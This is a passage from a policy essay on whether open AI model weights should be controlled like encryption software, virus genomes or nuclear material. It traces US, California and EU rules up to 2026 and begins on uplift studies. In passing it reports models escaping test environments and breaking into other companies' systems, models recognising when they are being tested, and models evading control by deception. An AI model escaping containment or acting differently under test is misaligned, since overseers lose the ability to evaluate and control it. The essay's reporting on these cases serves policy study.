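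Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute with the Commerce Department, which took over the licensing of civilian encryption in 1996. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. The American Association of University Professors supported him, arguing that code deserves the clearest protection when scholars use it to communicate.

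In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for a restriction, and that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech. But the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules. The two cases left open several questions, including whether a file that people run but cannot read, such as a model's weights, counts as speech.

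The export rules had by then become hard to defend. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Because the rules exempted printed books, his company later published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign firms also sold strong encryption, so American software companies were losing customers to products their government could not control.

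In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post publicly available encryption source code online if they told the government where it was. Companies could sell most encryption products abroad after a single review. The old policy did have some effect, because for years American companies exported web browsers with deliberately weakened encryption. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak version and that attackers could exploit it against anyone, including Americans.

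### Virus genomes and the H5N1 papers

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce similar disputes. Biologists, however, were less used to secrecy than nuclear scientists. Quist thinks nuclear scientists found peacetime secrecy easier to accept because so many had worked in secret during the war. Most biologists had not, and they were used to putting genetic sequences into public databases.

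Governments have strictly controlled the smallpox virus while allowing its genome to remain public. After the disease was eradicated, countries agreed to keep the remaining samples in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, which the World Health Organization inspects. Since 2004, anyone in the United States who possesses the virus without permission has faced at least 25 years in prison. Yet anyone can download its complete genome, which scientists published in the early 1990s because governments were planning to destroy the samples and the scientists wanted a permanent record.

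When the smallpox genome was published, nobody could make a virus of that size from a written sequence, so the sequence seemed harmless. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had made poliovirus, which has a far smaller genome, from published information. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt a relative of smallpox, and by then nobody could withdraw the smallpox genome.

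The American government likewise allowed scientists to publish their reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, but put the virus itself under strict control. An American advisory board on biosecurity had reviewed the research in 2005 and supported publication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy protested in the *New York Times* that the genome was the design for a weapon of mass destruction.

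The same board took a stricter view in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had studied whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December the board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed those details could have received them privately. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

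The compromise failed within four months, partly because officials found no practical way to decide who should receive the full papers and send them abroad lawfully. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay because they thought the findings might help countries recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

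The Dutch government had also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, so the question of whether he had needed a licence also went unanswered.

### When secrecy bought time

| | Hydrogen bomb design | Encryption software | Virus genomes | H5N1 studies |
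|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Five states, then at least two American amateurs | Constant, in many countries | Open to any laboratory with a sample | Two teams at about the same time |
| Holders before publication | Five governments and their cleared staff | Too many to count | Usually a few laboratories | Two teams, reviewers and officials |
| What a copy allows | Little without a weapons industry | Immediate use | Little without rare laboratory skills | Little without rare laboratory skills |
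| Value of open use | Small, mostly in fusion research | Very large | Large, for tests and vaccines | Disputed |

The best evidence that secrecy can work comes from before the 1946 act. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold their fission research from Nazi Germany, but he failed at first, partly because a French team refused. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to review papers before journals printed them, and promised authors that they would keep the credit for their discoveries. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to a material they could never get enough of.

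Quist believes that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. That is plausible, although Germany also put far less money and industry into the work. According to Grace's study of the episode, which Hatz reviews, Szilard's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. They also depended on unusual conditions, since only a few people knew the results and most of them feared the same enemy.

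Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American bomb project. Ord, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, concludes that rivals would stay close behind even a project guarded as heavily as wartime Los Alamos. The record on the hydrogen bomb is more mixed. China tested one less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while France took eight years. Lacking an idea can apparently delay a capable country for years, but nobody can predict which country or for how long.

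Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have succeeded indirectly, since there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon. Control of enriched uranium explains this better. Amateurs had worked out much about the hydrogen bomb by 1979, but this brought them no closer to having one. Similarly, the published smallpox genome has been less dangerous than a sample of the virus because making the virus from its genome is difficult, though the difference is shrinking as laboratories get better at making viruses.

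Encryption had no such second barrier, because someone who downloaded the program had the finished product. A model's weights are more like encryption software than a bomb design in this respect. The comparison is weaker where the danger lies in what people do with a model's answers. For example, someone who used a model to plan a biological attack would still need a laboratory. The comparison holds better for breaking into computers, which would require only the computer the model ran on.

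## 2019–2023: AI is compared to nuclear material, and how far the comparison holds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence in plausible prose. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others online, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the two middle versions in May and August while researchers looked for signs of misuse, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

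By then the delay had lost much of its purpose, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own version of the full model with about 50,000 dollars of cloud computing and put it online. OpenAI said in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. A model that turned out to be harmless is weak evidence about how to handle a dangerous one, though some critics concluded that the episode had been a publicity stunt. The idea of releasing a model in steps has lasted, and Özcan and colleagues still argue for a tiered approach to open weights. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so pausing between steps is the nearest available substitute.

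### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI made the GPT-2 decision without government involvement. Calls for official control became common only in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown millions of people what a language model could do. That February, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone leaked them publicly. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Warren Buffett had compared AI to the atomic bomb and, borrowing a remark of Einstein's, said AI could change everything "except how men think and behave".

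On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and he wanted outside experts to audit the results. He also said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. IBM's representative at the hearing, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and thought the government should regulate risky uses of AI instead.

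A week later Altman and two of his co-founders proposed an international counterpart. They thought the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful systems, with authority to inspect them, require audits and restrict their use. Less capable models, including open-source ones, would be exempt. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea.

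Between these two events the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement compared the size of the dangers but proposed no remedy, so a signatory could consistently oppose licences. Altman did propose licences and inspectors, but his proposals were aimed at the few companies that could train the largest models and would not have made it an offence to possess a copy of a model.

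### Hinton's comparison and LeCun's reply

Hinton applied the nuclear comparison to open weights at a conference in Toronto in February 2024. He said releasing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops, and he wanted regulators to stop companies from doing it. His reason was that wrongdoers can fine-tune the models, which applies to the weights, although *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) refers to source code. The article also reported that he had not signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought the economic incentives were too strong for anyone to slow AI down.

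The remark is an exaggeration if taken literally, because downloading a model does not give anyone a weapon. In his fuller argument, Hinton compares the weights to the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, which is the hard part to get. Muth has argued for more than a decade, including in *Open-Source Nukes* (2025), that scarce, well-guarded material protects the public better than secret designs do. He calls this a minority view, though the history of the hydrogen bomb article supports it. Hinton likens training a model to enriching uranium, and few criminals could afford to train one. Once a developer publishes the weights, an attacker needs to pay only for fine-tuning, which is cheap. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he called publishing the weights of large models "crazy", because it would make it easier for one person to design something like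 Covid.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disagreed with nearly all of this. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing the Llama models. AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb* quotes him as saying that AI "is not meant to kill people" and that he did not understand the analogy at all. He also said he would still favour open release if AI became powerful enough to affect humanity. His point about purpose only weakly answers Hinton, because governments license reactor fuel, which is not meant to kill people either.

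LeCun made a better argument in June 2026, after he had left Meta. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, he compared language models to the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he thinks the models spread knowledge rather than generate it, and that anyone who would block them as dangerous is a "medieval obscurantist". He accused companies such as Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he made the same comparison about an American order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models.

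LeCun went further in a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He said that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and that democracy and cultural diversity will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies own them all. He called the danger of cyberattacks and of recipes for biological weapons "very widely overstated".

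The printing press is a good comparison for a model that repeats what is already in libraries. But in the same speech, LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics. He accepted that models can invent new things "a little bit" in those fields, because a computer can check whether a new program or proof is correct. Breaking into computers, one of the two dangers he dismissed, fits this exception because it is largely a coding task and an attacker can check the result by trying it.

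### Uranium, nerve agents and weights compared

Hinton's comparison is about the cost of an ingredient, but governments rely on several other properties of uranium and nerve agents to control them. The two materials also differ from each other.

| Property | Enriched uranium | Nerve agents | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | High, because enrichment takes large plants | Low for the ingredients, higher for the skill | High before release, none afterwards |
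| Detectability | Radiation and stray particles | Instruments can identify a sample | A stored file gives no sign; running a large model takes a lot of hardware |
| Copying | Impossible | Every batch takes new ingredients | Perfect and almost free |
| Recall | Possible | Possible | Impossible once copies have spread |
| Quantity threshold | 25 kg of uranium-235, if highly enriched | 1 tonne per country, with much lower limits for most sites | One copy is enough |
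| Ordinary uses | Power, research, ship engines | Almost none | Very many |
| Producers | Few, mostly governments | Potentially many laboratories | Few companies at the frontier, many people who modify their models |
| Agreement about the danger | Nearly universal | Nearly universal | Leading researchers disagree |

Scarcity supports Hinton's comparison only until a model is released. Someone who steals 25 kilograms of uranium may have enough for one bomb, and the next thief has to steal more, but a published model can be copied without limit. At half a byte per weight, a model with three trillion weights takes up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found no obvious nuclear parallel to this. Published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the training. Release is therefore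 more consequential than Hinton's comparison implies, but controls designed for uranium would stop working once a copy was online.

Nerve agents are a better comparison than nuclear material in one respect, because governments control them even though their ingredients have never been scarce. But unlike model weights, sarin can't be copied and sent over the internet, so each new batch has to be made.

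Governments have also been able to recover or destroy dangerous materials. In 1994, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan with the Kazakh government's agreement. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Sarin can also spoil in storage, especially if impure. Model weights do not decay, although newer models make old ones less attractive to everyone, including attackers.

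Uranium is easier to inspect than AI models would be. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and find traces of material. Tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost adds that inspectors needn't be as capable as the plant they inspect, whereas evaluators may have to be as capable as a model to judge it. Rost also cites a finding that models can recognise tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy. A regulator could identify an exact copy of a listed model by the file's digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. Sarin's entry in the chemical schedules covers a family of molecules, but nobody has written a definition that covers a family of models.

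A threshold for models would have to measure something other than the amount someone holds. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ and GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. A limit of this kind is easy to check, but the ability it corresponds to rises as developers find ways to get more out of the same number of calculations, whereas the explosive power of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 has not changed since 1970.

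The most serious problem with the comparison is that AI has so many ordinary uses. Governments can outlaw private stocks of sarin because almost nobody loses anything from the ban. Uranium has valuable uses, but regulators can roughly judge an owner's intended use from how enriched it is. Sastry and colleagues concede that the uses of a capable model are much harder to infer. The closest chemical equivalent is probably phosgene, which the Chemical Weapons Convention lets factories use to make plastics. But phosgene is still easier to regulate, because a plastics factory uses it for one purpose, while a single user may ask a model for a hundred different things in a day.

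Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest AI companies, since no university or start-up can pay for a frontier training run. But these companies, unlike the first producers of enriched uranium, are private and based in rival countries, and some of the Chinese ones publish their models' weights.

Experts also disagree about AI. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Hinton, at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, called recent cases of models escaping their test environments "scary". He shared the stage with two other prominent researchers, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and The Current found no consensus among the pioneers about the technology's biggest challenges. Physicists in 1946 argued about who should control the bomb, but Hiroshima had already shown that it worked. Disagreement among experts does not show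 that the danger is small, but it helps a government that dislikes the burdens of control find a distinguished scientist who thinks control is unnecessary.

### Chips as the enrichment plant

Some researchers accept the nuclear comparison but apply it to the computer chips that train a model. Sastry and colleagues compare the mining and enrichment that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel or bomb material with the chip-making and training that turn raw materials into a model. A chip, which processes data, corresponds to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre full of chips corresponds to an enrichment plant.

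Chips have several of the properties that weights lack. A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building and a lot of electricity, all of which are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so regulators can count them, and someone who has none cannot use them. A single company dominates some steps in making chips, so the supply is more concentrated than for most nuclear equipment.

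Sastry and colleagues describe ways governments could use chips to control AI, although the 19 authors disagree about which would be wise. An international register could record who owns each advanced chip. Cloud companies could report customers who train very large models. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can work together, so that nobody could secretly assemble enough to train a frontier model. They could also build chips that require several parties to consent before a risky training run begins.

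Belfield, one of the 19, has described how such controls might grow into an international system. A company would first notify its government of a large training run, and later might need permission to begin. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips without having to see what the chips were computing. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. An International AI Agency would check each country's rules, and countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. That would be a stronger incentive to comply than the IAEA can offer, if those countries cannot make the chips themselves.

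The scheme depends on frontier training runs staying very large. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest run might need five gigawatts, about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses. If developers learned to spread training across many small sites, or to train with far fewer chips, inspectors would have less to find. Chips also give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot detect them as they might detect uranium. Sastry and colleagues expect chip controls mostly to delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it, and would use the extra time to build defences.

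Controlling chips would do little about weights that are already public, because running or fine-tuning a model takes far less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that published weights could undermine the whole system, and argue for this reason that rules should be adopted before the most dangerous models exist. Belfield's plan includes such a rule, under which regulators could eventually refuse to let a company release a model that failed its safety tests. This would control weights only at the point of publication, while a single company still has them.

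### Controlling the dangerous agent instead

One argument against controlling AI models to prevent biological or chemical attacks is that information may not be the highest barrier to making such weapons. The NTIA observed that someone still has to produce the pathogen, toxin or chemical, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. On this view, governments should focus on the ingredients of nerve agents, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already covers, and on the companies that make DNA to order.

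To screen an order, a DNA supplier compares the requested genetic sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and, if it finds a match, asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. Screening is attractive because it works whether the customer got the idea from an open-weight model, a hosted one or a textbook.

In practice the screening has gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Tighter rules could probably catch most such orders while burdening ordinary users much less than a ban on models would. The argument for screening orders instead of restricting models is weaker if a model can also supply the expertise, for example by explaining why an experiment failed. It would then make sense to do both.

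Cyberattacks involve no comparable material. An attacker needs a model, a computer to run it on and a target with a weakness, and no supplier can stop the attack by refusing an order. Defenders can also use models to find and repair faults before anyone exploits them. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Las Vegas conference, Hinton acknowledged the argument that defenders may have more resources, but answered that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. He exaggerates somewhat, because a well-run network has several layers of defence and an intruder who gets past one may be caught at the next. But hospitals and water companies often repair their software slowly, and an open-weight model is available to attackers on the day of its release.

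Loss of control doesn't depend on a precursor chemical that governments could restrict either. The same report lists cases from the summer of 2026 in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into other companies' systems. Meta's did so during a security test, after a testing partner had connected it to the internet by mistake. Hinton expects more capable models to have more complicated intentions and to get better at escaping, and he doubts that people can keep control simply by locking them in. Such a model would physically need only hardware to run on, so chips and data centres are again the obvious place for controls. The break-ins involved models from major developers, so they are better evidence of careless testing than of a danger peculiar to open weights, but they do show that a model can do damage without a laboratory.

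The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful where the danger comes from software alone. Ordinary and harmful uses are also hardest to separate there, because a model that finds a flaw for an engineer to repair has also found one that an attacker could use.

### Lessons from a comparison that does not fit

Scholars have made the nuclear comparison often enough for Hatz to systematically review 43 works that draw on it. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English that mentioned both AI and nuclear governance, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI and explicitly draw lessons from nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

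Hatz sorts these works into four problem areas. One is the early development of powerful technologies. Works in this area cover the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, found that between 1944 and 1951 powerful people seriously considered plans that would normally have seemed naive. Another area is security and rivalry between states. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction and suggest that countries might hold back from a bid for AI supremacy if rivals could sabotage their data centres.

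A larger debate is about international institutions, and the IAEA is often both proposed and criticised as a model. Most works that discuss it also stress that software is hard to monitor, that companies do most of the research, and that AI changes faster than institutions do. Baker is more hopeful and thinks inspections could work if they focused on chips.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It gives researchers an established vocabulary for deterrence and stability, as well as warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, which Boudreaux and colleagues read as a lesson against proposals that lock in one country's lead. People can also propose something equally ambitious for AI without seeming absurd, because governments once discussed handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

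This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but her method favours that conclusion. A review limited to works that draw lessons from the nuclear case will mostly include authors who thought it had some. She mentions only in passing the magazine articles by several of the comparison's harshest critics. A proposal can also be respectable and still fail, as Baruch's did.

The remaining works, on domestic safety rules, are the most optimistic. They draw on the rules for nuclear power stations, whose owners must show in advance that the risks are acceptably low, report accidents and carry insurance against a disaster. Wasil and colleagues would similarly make AI developers prove that certain risks stay below a set limit. Trout would borrow from nuclear liability law, which usually makes a plant's operator pay for the damage. Rules like these suit a company that runs a hosted model, because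 it resembles the operator of a power station. After an open release, anyone who downloads the weights can be an operator, and most of them could not pay for the damage from a disaster.

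## 2024–2025: the first rules exempt published weights

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined the most worrying AI models as "dual-use foundation models". A model qualified if it had at least tens of billions of weights, suited many kinds of work, and was very good at tasks that seriously threatened security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and safeguards did not exempt it. These two provisions matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify them and remove safeguards.

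The order did not restrict publication. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of such models. The department passed the work to the NTIA, its telecommunications agency, which published its report on 30 July 2024.

### The NTIA decides to wait

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and leaving open models alone or promoting them. Under the first option, the government could have banned the publication of some weights, controlled their export, licensed the firms that received them or required official approval before a release. It could also have made developers widen access in stages, as OpenAI had done voluntarily with GPT-2.

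Restrictions might have made it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, and might have slowed rival countries that were building on American work. But researchers would have lost access to the models they study, and investment and talent might have moved to countries with looser rules. If those countries kept publishing weights, Americans would have faced much the same risk. The NTIA also noted that people were already making abusive sexual images with models too small to meet the order's definition, so a rule based on size would not have covered that harm.

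The NTIA judged these risks by the marginal-risk test. Suppose a novice with a search engine and a hosted model had a 1 per cent chance of completing some dangerous task, and a newly published model raised it to 1.2 per cent. The marginal risk of the release would be 0.2 percentage points, and regulators would weigh that against the release's added benefits. The real figures are unknown, but in 2024 the NTIA thought the difference was small. It found that no model, open or hosted, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet already did. Attackers could also get free hacking tools and might not switch to AI. The agency expected the largest near-term increase to be in phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords.

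NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was too little evidence either to restrict weights or to rule out restricting them later. It proposed a three-step procedure. The government would first collect evidence, partly by testing hosted models, since open-weight models would probably have the same abilities later. For each risk, it would then choose something to measure, a threshold and a set of possible responses. Finally, it would act if a measurement crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. The response might be a ban on publishing certain weights, a restriction on laboratory materials or better protection for likely targets.

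This plan was sensible if the government had time to act. The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a hosted model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that this took 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. By late 2026 the gap on one common index was two to three months, which is very little time to test a model, agree that it is dangerous and write a rule. The NTIA had also postponed setting thresholds, and admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than six months after the report came out.

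### Control number 4E091

A week before Biden left office, another part of the Commerce Department issued the first American export control on the weights of general-purpose AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) mainly concerned chips, but it added entry 4E091 to the list of goods and technologies that need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations, unless the developer had published them.

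For a simple model the number of calculations is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of pieces of training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, had 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion word fragments:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is well under half the threshold, and the Bureau knew of no open-weight model that exceeded it.

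A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allied countries and for companies based in them that stored the weights securely. Officials would have refused licences for other destinations by default. The Bureau explained that one leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to all the model's capabilities. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export law. It did not restrict foreigners from using a hosted model over the internet, because the weights stayed where they were.

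The drafters anticipated distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. If more than a tenth of the new model's training used unpublished data from a single older model with unpublished weights, the developer had to add the calculations used to train the older model to the new model's total. A small model distilled from a large unpublished one could therefore still be controlled.

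4E091 was a partial control compared with the rules for enriched uranium. It had a list entry, export licences and penalties, but an American company needed no permission to train a model or keep its weights in the United States. It also did not apply to published weights. That exclusion is much older than the rule. Its current wording, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), defines software or technology as "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from an open website. Export law then no longer covers it.

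Suppose an American company had used 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train a model better than any published one. It would have needed a licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, and officials would presumably have refused. But it could have put the same weights on a public website without a licence, and anyone could then have downloaded them, including the Brazilian customer and the Chinese army.

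The release could have freed other companies' weights too. The rule did not cover an unpublished model trained with fewer calculations than it would take to match the best published one. If matching the new release took 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, a rival's unpublished model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would no longer be controlled. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described the threshold as floating upwards with each stronger release. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would steal an unpublished model if a better one was free. That is probably right, but it meant that whichever developer published the strongest model, in any country, would set the threshold for American controls.

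Developers could also fine-tune a published model without making it subject to the controls. The extra training could use up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule and that it was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The department had drafted a replacement for the chip controls, but Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that it withdrew the draft in March 2026 without giving a reason. Control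 number 4E091 stayed in the Code but was never enforced, and the department used a separate directive to restrict a hosted model in June 2026.

### California and the European Union

California's legislature came closer to restricting publication in August 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on essential services that did at least $500 million of damage.

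The bill had no exemption for open weights. It required developers to consider what other people might do with modified versions of their models, including versions that those people had fine-tuned cheaply. Fei-Fei Li argued that this would discourage companies from publishing models, because they could be held responsible for misuse they could not prevent. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it.

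Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in a risky setting, and said that small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It applies to both open and hosted models but does not let the state stop a release.

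The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives open models a partial exemption. Most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Meta's Llama licence would probably not have qualified, since it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

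The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The largest Llama 3.1 model was well over this threshold, but below California's threshold and the one in the American export rule. Özcan and colleagues note that, for open-weight models, the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, emphasises safeguards and documentation before release more than monitoring afterwards.

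These duties began in August 2025, but developers had two more years to comply for models already on the market. The European Commission's power to fine developers was due to begin in August 2026. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though this would come too late for published weights. In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the Act, mainly by delaying its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but did not propose changing the dividing line for open models.

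### Why governments left published weights alone

In July 2025 the Trump administration moved from tolerating open weights to promoting them. Its AI Action Plan said that open models could become world standards in business and research, and that the United States should make sure the leading ones were based on American values. It let developers decide whether to publish their models. It also asked the NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed monitoring open models for danger, to help small businesses adopt them. The plan treated biological weapons as a serious risk, but its main remedy was to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

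Officials most often said they left published weights alone because the evidence of risk was weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", and cited the NTIA's promise to keep watching. Most of the tests that might have changed this judgement came later. But the Bureau did not hold unpublished weights to the same standard of evidence, and was willing to control them based on a forecast about the next generation of models. The reason may be that companies already kept their best weights secret, so a licence requirement was a small burden, whereas a ban on publication would have hurt researchers and small firms that used open models every day.

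Doubts about enforcement also mattered. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law journal article, argues that agencies held back from controlling AI software because many such controls would not work. The Bureau made a similar point about models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, which were already stored all over the world. This argument is convincing for models already published but much less so for a new one, because before publication only one company has the weights and the government knows where to find that company. Still, an American rule could have stopped Meta from publishing a model, but it could not have stopped DeepSeek from doing so.

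Free-speech law probably mattered less. Several organisations told the NTIA that publishing weights was protected speech, and some relied on the *Bernstein* encryption case, while the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that there was no general right to distribute weights. The NTIA left the question open. But the exclusion for published material already has exceptions. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Commerce officials could have tried to add model weights and let the courts decide. The European Union, which has no First Amendment, also favoured open models.

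Industrial policy explains the European exemption and the American plan better than a lack of evidence does. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral. The American plan came six months after China's DeepSeek released R1, and it treated open models as a way to win users abroad. Industrial policy explains the NTIA's report less well, because the agency expressly kept the option of restricting weights. Officials who were waiting for evidence could support restrictions once a model failed a test, but those who wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones would also have to believe that the danger was worse than losing the market.

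## 2024–2026: tests of how dangerous open models are, and of removing dangerous knowledge from them

In 2024 the NTIA left open the possibility of restricting model weights if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Much of the evidence since then comes from uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a risky task with an AI model than without one. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group may use a model and the internet, and the other only the internet. Ideally, the people who score the results do not know who had the model. If 10 per cent of the internet-only group and 15 per cent of the model group succeed, the model has made success 1.5 times as likely.

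A comparison group with only internet access shows what people could have done without the model. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which 17 people questioned an open-weight Llama model about a dangerous virus. The test had no internet-only group, so it could show that the model helped more without its safeguards but not that it was better than a search engine.

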